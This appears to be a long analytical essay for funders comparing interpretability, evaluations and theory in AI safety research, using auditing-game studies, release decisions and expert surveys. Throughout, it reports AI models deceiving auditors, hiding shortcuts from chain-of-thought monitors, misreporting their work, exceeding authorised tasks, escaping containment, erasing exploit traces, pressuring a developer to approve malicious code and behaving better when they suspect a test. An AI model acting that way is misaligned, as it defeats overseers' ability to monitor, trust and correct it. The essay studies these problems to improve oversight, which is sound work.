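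Whether questioning a model works better than looking inside it should depend on whether the model tells the truth about itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by training 720 small models to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to break a safety policy given the level of oversight and nine other facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and some had no training in explaining it. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one other kind of information, and then predicted the model's remaining decisions. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

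| What the auditor saw | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's own explanation | 76.4 | **81.8** | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | **79.7** | 79.4 | **78.7** |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. It helped in all three conditions, and a simpler method from the same family helped nearly as much. The other internal tools added almost nothing. Their output depended mostly on which facts were in the input, and hardly at all on whether those facts affected the decision.

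Suppose an auditor can use only one source of extra information and thinks the model's explanations are true with probability q and false otherwise. Asking the model is better when

81.8q + 73.1(1 − q) > 79.4q + 78.7(1 − q)

which requires q to be above 0.7. The exact threshold is uncertain because each score has a margin of about two points. But it shows that this contest can't rank the two methods for someone who hasn't decided how likely a model is to deceive them, which was also what separated the funders who worried about visible failure from those who worried about concealment.

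### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The way researchers plant a flaw may leave traces that a natural flaw wouldn't. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small models by seven different methods. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often in all its versions, then tested how well four interpretability tools could detect the quirks.

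The results varied widely with the training method. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With it, an investigator identified the quirk 41% of the time on average. The rate was about 11% when the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a flaw might arise by accident, and 16% when they trained a fresh model to imitate the outputs of a quirky one. The ranking of training methods also changed from one quirk to another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer medical questions. Three internal methods all helped an auditor find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made age bias harder to find.

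Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested models without planting flaws. They ran the models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for odd behaviour and edit the prompts to find its cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread the range of a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error occurred once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

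The researchers then showed another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Claude did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than by reading the conversation alone, although all three interpretability tools had helped to find planted flaws. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

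Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A planted flaw often appears in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt itself. The tools' outputs nearly always described both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

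This is the strongest evidence against treating success in auditing games as a measure of practical value, though it covers only part of what interpretability researchers do. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. That rule excluded steering, the method that revealed the hidden misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test also works only for behaviours whose causes researchers can find by editing a prompt. Interpretability should be most useful when they can't find the causes this way, such as when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, but then they have no known cause to check a prediction against.

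Defenders of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting ideas to check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined the four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had been used this way. In one, the autoencoder's descriptions led Anthropic to faulty training data that had made Claude answer English prompts in Russian. In all four, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle much, and a cause may be easier to guess once somebody has found it, because the researcher describing the behaviour already knows which details matter.

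### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The tests that did most to change the direction of interpretability were simpler than auditing games. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are among the oldest ways of reading a network. A linear probe gives each number in an activation h a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w · h + b

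Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b using labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The rival classifiers used a sparse autoencoder's features instead of the original numbers. Supporters hoped this would make the classifiers more reliable when labelled examples were scarce or the data changed.

In one such test, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used sparse autoencoders to try to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Linear probes did better and needed far fewer resources, which helped persuade the team to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison under difficult conditions. Sparse autoencoders did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. They also seemed promising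 for finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods gave similar results. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, described these results as "substantially more negative" than the team's preliminary ones from a few months earlier.

These experiments are good evidence about sparse autoencoders as classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out other uses, and classification is a poor test of a tool meant to reveal things nobody thought to label. The linear probes that did better also use a model's internals, so the result was partly a success for a simpler form of interpretability. It would look like a defeat for the whole agenda to anyone who treated sparse autoencoders as representative of it.

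### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

After these results, the DeepMind team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team recommends that researchers choose a measurable task connected to a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only when those fail. It says researchers can still follow their curiosity, but should set a time limit and then check what they have learned against such a task. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the Sonnet 4.5 case as an example, because plain steering worked better there than more complex methods. Nanda, who leads the team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* estimated that 30–60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability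 in 2025.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao argues that this would make it much easier to find out what is going on in a model. The post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* makes the stronger claim that a complete understanding might let developers guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly, whereas better probes only add to existing methods. If that is right, a tool's score on today's benchmarks is little help to a funder judging a programme whose main benefit would come at the end.

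A commenter on Google DeepMind's post added that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics would benefit the world, especially before he had worked it out. But this example, like the cases in Project Hindsight and TRACES, leaves out the programmes that never proved useful.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to scoring interpretability against other methods on the same benchmark. Interpretability researchers have to spend resources on getting access to a model's internals, while their competitors just prompt it. The methods that survive are those that raise the score, whether or not anybody understands the model better. This is a real drawback of judging research by benchmarks. Still, someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know about its flaws, and if prompting reveals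 them with fewer resources, the extra understanding has no value for that decision. It might have value for a later one, but this argument from option value needs evidence that the research programme is making progress.

Researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability can also offer intermediate evidence. Gao points to progress in finding smaller circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a task) that faithfully explain the network's behaviour. Anyone can check a circuit by removing everything outside it and seeing whether the behaviour remains. It is less clear whether such progress leads to safer models, because interpretability researchers' own measures of progress have misled them before, as reconstruction scores did with sparse autoencoders.

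Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found something similar in the newer tool. Early in training, its scores improved on every task they tried. With further training, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing which period a book came from and how the model had solved a mathematics problem. They suggest the tool was dropping information that is useful to an auditor but does little to help reconstruct the activation.

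Supporters of ambitious interpretability are therefore right that a poor score today doesn't show that a long programme will fail. But unless the programme's milestones are linked to a safety problem, a funder can't tell whether it needs ten more years or will never work.

### What the next grant would add

Even a perfectly realistic contest would mostly compare tools as they are, while a funder wants to know what more money would add. Suppose that questioning models finds 58 of 100 flaws. One internal tool finds 45, but questioning also finds 40 of those, so the tool adds five. A weaker internal tool finds 20, but 15 of them are new. The weaker tool is the better addition for anyone who already questions models, yet a table of success rates would rank it last. Benchmarks could report which flaws only one tool finds, and the two cases from *AuditBench* suggest that the results would vary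 a lot from flaw to flaw.

Two of these studies come closer to measuring marginal value. In *AuditBench*, adding a helper model to the raw-text technique raised its success rate from about 35% to 58%. The underlying method didn't change, so the whole gain came from engineering. In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent try to improve on the best internal tool. It tested 78 variants in about 25 hours, for about $600, and gained one or two percentage points. If researchers regularly published figures like these for several techniques, a funder could compare how fast each one improves with further spending. The comparison would still cover only existing techniques, and much of the value of a grant to an agenda may lie in tools that nobody has thought of yet.

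A tool's advantage can also shrink as models improve. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess the age or native language of a text's author, or when a book was written. It usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with just the text. A stronger auditor may need less help from internal tools, at least for questions that a careful reader could answer. But a stronger target may hide more, and a test on Qwen3-8B can't show which effect will be larger.

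### A comparable test for theory

None of these tests can include theoretical work. A theorem about agents doesn't give an auditor a tool to use on a model, so theory would score zero in *AuditBench* however useful it was. This creates another bias, because interpretability researchers and evaluators can show funders a success rate, good or bad, while theorists have none to show.

The closest equivalent would be for theorists to publish predictions about trained models before anyone does the training. Karvonen and colleagues already use most of this design. They state a specific change, ask whether it will alter a behaviour, run the experiment, and measure a tool by how much it improves the predictions. For theory, the change would be to a training method instead of a prompt. Two equally able groups of forecasters would give probabilities, but only the first would know the theory. A standard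 score for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the first group says 90%, the second says 60% and the event happens, their scores are 0.01 and 0.16. Over many predictions, the gap between the groups' average scores would measure how much knowing the theory improves forecasts.

Some existing work partly takes this form. Bostrom's 2014 description of an AI that behaves well under observation fits the Sonnet 4.5 case, but he gave no probability and didn't say which training methods would produce the behaviour, so it is hard to judge how much credit the prediction deserves. Hubinger gave probabilities for his three routes to misalignment, but those were estimates of risk, and no control group made estimates without his arguments.

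Thornley's work on shutdown has come closer to an experiment. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds, using a reward designed to produce the preferences his theory requires. The agents learned to choose roughly at random between shorter and longer runs, while still pursuing their goal within each. This supports the theory's assumption that training can produce such preferences, at least in very simple agents. A stronger test would put similar agents in an unfamiliar situation where they could prevent a shutdown by giving something up. Thornley's theory predicts that they won't, and theorists could say in advance how often they expect that prediction to fail.

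A failed prediction would be harder to interpret than a failed search for a planted flaw, because the theory might be wrong or the training might not have produced the preferences the theory assumes. A successful prediction would also be limited evidence, since an experiment on current models can't reproduce the sudden jump in ability that would make theory most valuable. Some theorists have no predictions to test yet because they are still working out which concepts to use. If funders relied on such tests, they would favour theory about small models that researchers can train now, which Wentworth could fairly call another example of the streetlight effect.

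## Observed effects on real decisions about AI models

A tool can do well in a controlled test and still do no good, because developers might make the same choices without it. Several events from 2025 and 2026 show research results reaching people who had a decision to make. To value the research, one has to know which decision changed, which result changed it and what the developer would probably have done otherwise. If a result raises the chance that a company holds back a model from p₀ to p₁, and holding it back reduces expected harm by D, the result is worth

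(p₁ − p₀) × D

for that decision. The public usually learns only what the company decided.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) adds that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal article did not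 identify the evaluations.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said the model was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. This improvement and the model's faults might be related, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep its limits.

This is the clearest public case of evaluations changing a release. Jain's reasons all concern how the model behaved and reported its work, which testers can observe without looking inside it. It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done without the tests, because it was already under pressure. Since July, two of its models had escaped containment and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face, and another had accessed an Australian health database. A week before the decision, OpenAI had said it would pause training its top models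 on tasks involving external tools. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for slower development. Suppose OpenAI had a 30% chance of holding the model back under this pressure alone, and a 90% chance with the alignment tests as well. We would then credit the tests with 60% of D.

D may also be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If OpenAI would have released that model then anyway, shelving GPT-6.1 prevented only the harm it would have done in a few weeks of use. If OpenAI used the extra time to fix the faults, D also includes the benefit of a safer successor.

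OpenAI's published comparisons don't show which happened. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the new model's abilities and lower prices. The system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, gives more detail. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's main findings, which compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra rather than the shelved model. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

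A decline in honest reporting, which is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, was not enough by itself to stop a release in November. The decline may have been smaller this time, or new safeguards may have made up for it, since OpenAI had expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of models in internal training and testing. Scores for all three models on the same tests would help to separate these explanations.

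### Interpretability in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic devoted 65 pages of its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 44% of the document, to alignment. Of these, 26 pages covered evidence from inside the model, including an experiment in which suppressing the model's recognition of tests raised misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%. After this result, a perfect score no longer showed that the model would behave well when it did not recognise a test. Anthropic still released the model in September 2025.

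The experiment may still have influenced later decisions. If it prompted Anthropic's search for the dataset that had taught Claude Opus 4.5 to recognise tests, interpretability deserves some of the credit. But evaluators might have started the same search after seeing a model remark that it was in a test, in which case the steering would mainly have added an estimate of how much the problem mattered.

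Interpretability seems to have confirmed a suspicion about Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The model's actions had already raised concern. In one incident, it erased the traces of an exploit from a project's history. The newsletter writer akulakov describes incidents in which internal features linked to concealment were active while the model's written reasoning showed no sign of it. This evidence made an innocent explanation less likely.

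Anthropic used interpretability to trace Claude's answers in Russian to the training data behind them, which led to a practical change. But if Anthropic's staff could have guessed the cause from the behaviour alone, as Claude Opus 4.8 later did, interpretability saved them some time without changing what they eventually fixed.

In these cases, interpretability improved explanations, but there is less evidence that it changed release decisions. The tools may add little, or Anthropic may not have had a result alarming enough to stop a release. These two possibilities would justify very different grants. Distinguishing between them would require knowing what Anthropic would have done if the Sonnet 4.5 experiment had revealed misbehaviour at a rate of 80% instead of 8%.

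### Google's accidental penalty

The best evidence of what happens without a piece of research comes from a mistake at Google. The research was on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI models read a model's written reasoning to check for harmful plans. In July 2025, about forty researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a position paper calling this a new and fragile opportunity, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). Monitoring is fragile partly because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan can learn to carry out the plan without writing it down.

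*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who looked only at the written reasoning would have thought the training was working.

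This resembles a natural experiment, in which an unplanned event changes one condition and researchers compare the results. Google does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident gives some idea of what its models would be like if it did, and so of the value of the advice.

The comparison is limited to a single run, and other differences in training could have contributed to the change. Google might also have adopted the same policy after noticing the effect itself, but the effect would have been easy to miss because the obvious measurement had improved by 61%. The earlier research gave Google a reason to count the shortcuts that the model did not mention.

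Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's safety report, in which the company says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. In the same report, Google urges other developers to keep their models' reasoning transparent. This is good evidence that Google adopted the position paper's advice, although Google DeepMind staff helped write the paper and might have given their employer the same advice without publishing it.

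A company can accept the advice not to train against chains of thought and still fail to follow it. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, which scores the model during training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed far fewer chains of thought, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. If Google and Anthropic used the same method to measure how often models take shortcuts without mentioning them, these accidents could show how the effect grows with exposure. Deliberate experiments on small models would give a cleaner answer.

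The position paper also asked developers to report how easy their models are to monitor, and to weigh this when deciding whether to train or release them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this monitoring in some tests. It released both models. OpenAI may have weighed this decline and decided that other considerations mattered more, but publishing the results doesn't show that they affected the decision.

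It is also unclear which agenda should get the credit. Theorists could claim some of it, because people can work out by argument alone that punishing a model for admitting misbehaviour gives it an incentive to stop. Evaluators could also claim some for measuring the effect. Nobody could tell whose work persuaded Google without knowing what was said in its internal discussions.

### Models that suspect a test

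The evidence behind release decisions may be getting worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

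Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 8% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, its overall rate of misbehaviour will be

0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 8% = 0.32%

or about three incidents in 1,000 runs. Only 40 of those runs say anything about how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. If testers saw no misbehaviour in those 40, a true rate as high as 7% would still be consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. If all 1,000 runs had been informative, a clean result would have ruled out anything above about 0.3%.

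The 96% figure doesn't show that the tests are this uninformative. A model can consider that it is in a test without believing it, or believe it without behaving differently. It might also suspect a test when dealing with real users, in which case its behaviour in tests could be fairly representative. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that if it carried out a certain attack, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model with that worry might behave well outside tests too, as long as it thinks researchers could be watching. However, counts based on written reasoning can miss suspicions a model doesn't write down. Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without saying so, and OpenAI reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

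The difficulty of comparing alignment agendas has already made one real result hard to interpret. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A developer who credits training can treat the improvement as a reason to release the newer models, but if they did better because they recognized the evaluation, the result is little guide to how they will behave in use.

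Evaluators can also dismiss bad behaviour too easily when a model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

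### Whether this makes interpretability more valuable

If models behave well because they recognise tests, evaluators need a way to find out how those models would behave if they didn't. Interpretability gave them a way to do this for Sonnet 4.5. It could also help with the concealed misalignment that Hubinger expects. But interpretability becomes more valuable only if it still works on the models for which behavioural tests fail.

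Suppose that tests alone catch 60 of 100 dangerous models, and that adding interpretability catches 10 more. Later models recognise tests more often, so tests alone catch only 20. If researchers can use interpretability to suppress most of that recognition, the two methods together might still catch 65, and interpretability would add 45. If they can suppress only a little of it, the two together might catch 25, and interpretability would add five, half as much as before, even though the tests have become much worse.

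Steering a model to suppress its recognition of tests does not fix a test that never gives the model an opportunity to do what the evaluators fear. Large changes to a model's activations can also make it behave oddly for reasons unrelated to tests, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of equally large changes in random directions. The false confessions in *AuditBench* show how steering can mislead an auditor.

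Developers can also remove training data that teaches models to recognise tests, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5, or make the tests more realistic. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, where it received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as the earlier model Sol. OpenAI also monitors all tool use by the released model, which takes significant computing power. This monitoring covers real behaviour, but it may catch a harmful action only after the model has taken it. Interpretability deserves extra money if it would add more than these alternatives would for the same amount.

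### What release decisions leave out

When a company holds back a dangerous model, the harm it would have done never happens, so nobody can count it. OpenAI could estimate some of that harm for GPT-6.1 Astra by running the shelved model on past tasks, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, and publishing how often the model overstepped its authority. But this would miss harm that arises only in unfamiliar situations. Shortly after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

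Companies also choose what to publish. A cancelled release attracts attention and can make a developer look responsible, while a safety result that managers read and ignored may never become public. Counting only published cases would then make research look more influential than it is. It could also make research look less influential, because a company might quietly fix an embarrassing fault and never mention the tool that found it. Differences between agendas in the number of published successes therefore partly reflect what companies choose to disclose.

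Even a complete list of release decisions would be biased towards evaluations. Evaluators produce results shortly before a company must decide, in a form it can compare with a standard. An interpretability tool that helps repair training data is used months earlier. Theory might help a team choose a safer design years before that, so the company would have no dangerous model to hold back.

Some harm doesn't depend on a model's release. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card describes how a model working inside the company could alter evaluation code, generate unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. These actions could look like ordinary work and compromise the safety measures for later models. Withholding a model from release would not remove this risk if the model continued to do research inside the company. Research that made internal use safer could therefore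 be valuable even if it never changed a release.

### What embedded assessors could record

Outside evaluators working inside the companies could fill in some of the missing information. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to bank examiners who work on site. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

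Assessors would help most in comparing agendas by recording what managers planned before those managers saw a result. They could ask managers how likely a model is to be released on schedule, and ask again after each piece of evidence. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Chance of release if managers see tests first | Chance of release if they see interpretability first |
|---|---|---|
| Before either result | 90% | 90% |
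| After the first result | 40% | 60% |
| After both results | 25% | 25% |

If a hypothetical manager sees the test results first, the tests lower the chance of release by 50 percentage points and interpretability lowers it by another 15. If the manager sees the interpretability results first, interpretability lowers it by 30 points and the tests by another 35. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving tests 42.5 points and interpretability 22.5. A real manager can see the results for the first time only once, so assessors would need to show them to different managers in different orders. Assessors would also need many decisions, because one group of managers might be more cautious than the other.

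The record would have to include results that changed nothing, or it would have the same selection bias as what companies already publish. It should also cover decisions about training data, monitoring and internal use, which happen more often than major releases. After an accident like Google's, assessors could note who noticed the problem, which earlier work they knew about and how long the repair took. When a team rejects a design, assessors could note where the argument against it came from. Theorists' work could then appear in the record, but only if it applies to systems a company is already considering.

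These records would have their own biases. Managers who know that assessors are watching may exaggerate how much safety evidence influences their decisions. Redactions could remove the most informative cases, and Anthropic has already redacted METR's analysis of what limits the speed of its research. The assessors also have a stake in the answer, since METR and Apollo sell or promote evaluations and Goodfire does the same for interpretability. None of the four organisations works mainly on theory.

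## Expert elicitation: surveys and exercises that rank research

Nobody keeps such records yet, so a funder who wants to compare agendas today mostly has to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this, in which the organisers choose whom to ask, fix the questions and combine the answers. The answers can be ratings, amounts of money or comparisons between pairs of projects. Auditing games and release decisions tend to leave out theory, but a questionnaire can include it alongside interpretability and evaluations.

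### A ranking of 76 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the most detailed ranking in May 2025. As O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Expert Survey*, they invited 515 researchers, and 53 answered. They divided technical research on AI safety and security into 105 areas, grouped into 20 categories. Respondents picked the categories they knew about and rated the areas in them from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") on two statements:

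- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra money over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

An area's score is

promise = average importance × average tractability

so the maximum is 25. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76. The table gives the results for nine of them.

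| Area | Raters | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 3 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14–15 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14 |
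| Eliciting latent knowledge | 8 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 10 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 53 |
| Embedded agency | 11 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 6–7 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

O'Brien and colleagues count six of the top ten areas as aiming to improve evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. The highest of the six areas in the survey's theory category ranked 45th.

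Different kinds of interpretability work ranked far apart. Work on checking and applying interpretability methods came 13th, while feature and circuit analysis, which is closer to Gao's ambition of fully understanding networks, came 60th. Embedded agency, a branch of theory about agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th. A funder who moved money from theory to interpretability because of this survey could therefore end up funding lower-ranked work.

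Feature and circuit analysis received a low score, but respondents disagreed sharply about it. Seven people rated its importance, and the published average (3.43) and variance (2.95) fit only two sets of answers. Either four people gave it a 4 or 5 and three gave it a 1 or 2, or five gave it a 4 or 5 and two gave it a 1. In both cases, nobody gave the neutral score of 3, even though it is the closest to the average. Respondents disagreed even more about verifiable architectures, and much less about evaluation methodology.

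A single respondent could have changed the top of the list. Only three people rated the importance of the first-placed area, and all three gave it a 5. If one had answered 3 instead, the area's average importance would have been 4.33 and its promise 4.33 × 4.25 = 18.42, putting it sixth. If one had skipped the question, the area would have had too few ratings to appear. The survey collected 546 assessments for 105 areas, or about five each.

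Theory's low position depends less on any single rating. Eleven people rated embedded agency, and if one of them had rated its importance two points higher, the area would have moved only from 59th to 56th. But different people rated different areas. Respondents who chose the theory category rated embedded agency, those who chose interpretability rated circuits, and many may never have compared the two. The ranking therefore assumes that a decision theorist and someone who builds tests for cyberattacks mean the same thing by a 4.

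Promise scores are also a poor measure of how much better one area is than another. The top area scored 1.9 times as much as embedded agency, but it would have scored 2.4 times as much if O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5.

### How the questions shaped the answers

The survey gives higher scores to research that makes measurable progress within two years. It therefore can't test Wentworth's complaint about streetlighting (choosing problems because they are tractable rather than because they matter), since work with visible results would score higher even if he were right.

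The amount of money also suits some agendas better than others. At $200,000 per person per year, $10 million would employ 25 people for two years. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 12 people doing technical work on theory and 100 on evaluations. Theory would have to triple in size almost at once to use the money. A respondent who thought theory was badly underfunded could still doubt that theory groups could hire enough able people in time.

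Eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows, shows the effect of the definition most clearly. It is the problem Alice gives up on in Wentworth's story. Respondents rated it almost as important as validating interpretability methods (4.25 against 4.38), but it ranked 26 places lower, mainly because they thought it less tractable. On importance alone it would have tied for 19th instead of coming 39th. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition disadvantages long-term work. They list this area, along with several in computer security, as probably needing a larger programme lasting several years.

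Embedded agency wouldn't gain in the same way, since it ranks 58th on importance alone. The survey can't show whether respondents think it would do little good even if theorists solved it, or whether it ranks low because the importance question sets a low threshold for severe harm. A cyberattack or a misused biology model could kill 100 people well before anyone builds a system far beyond human ability. Someone who thinks theory matters mainly for such systems could agree only weakly that solving embedded agency would reduce the risk of 100 deaths, and the question doesn't give more weight to preventing extinction.

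Surveys that set no two-year limit produce similar rankings. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, posted a questionnaire on LessWrong, and about 125 alignment researchers filled it in. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that respondents were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, and least excited about theoretical approaches. So the two-year definition can't fully explain theory's low rank. But the questionnaire used the word "promising", which left respondents to decide what to count, and some may have had quick results in mind anyway.

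The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 were most excited about mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering how a network works), black-box evaluations and governance. A year later, feature and circuit analysis came 60th in the Institute's survey. Opinion may have turned against mechanistic interpretability, or the two groups may never have agreed. Several interviewees also thought the field had relied too much on theoretical argument. Many criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much of the early work on theory, but nobody from there was available for an interview.

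### An exercise that counted existing work

Neither of these surveys adjusted its ranking for how many people already work on an area. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, tried to do so for AI security, which covers the theft of models, attacks on them and attacks by them. Their exercise drew on more than 20 experts. Five interviews helped to produce an initial list of projects, and 14 people from industry, government and civil society added to it at a workshop and scored each project's importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each of the 68 projects would take, and researchers searched public sources for existing efforts. The final score was

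cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term assumes that everyone working on a project contributes equally, so if nine groups are already at work, a tenth gets credit for a tenth of the value. A funder needs to know the marginal value of adding that group, which is different from an equal share of the total. Still, a rough penalty for crowding brings the score closer to the marginal value than no penalty would.

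Ranking the projects by cost-effectiveness instead of importance changed the order almost completely, and only two projects made the top ten on both lists. A national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI systems came first for importance but scored only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. A public collection of security guides and tools came first for cost-effectiveness, with 2.29, although its importance score was less than a fifth of the national strategy's.

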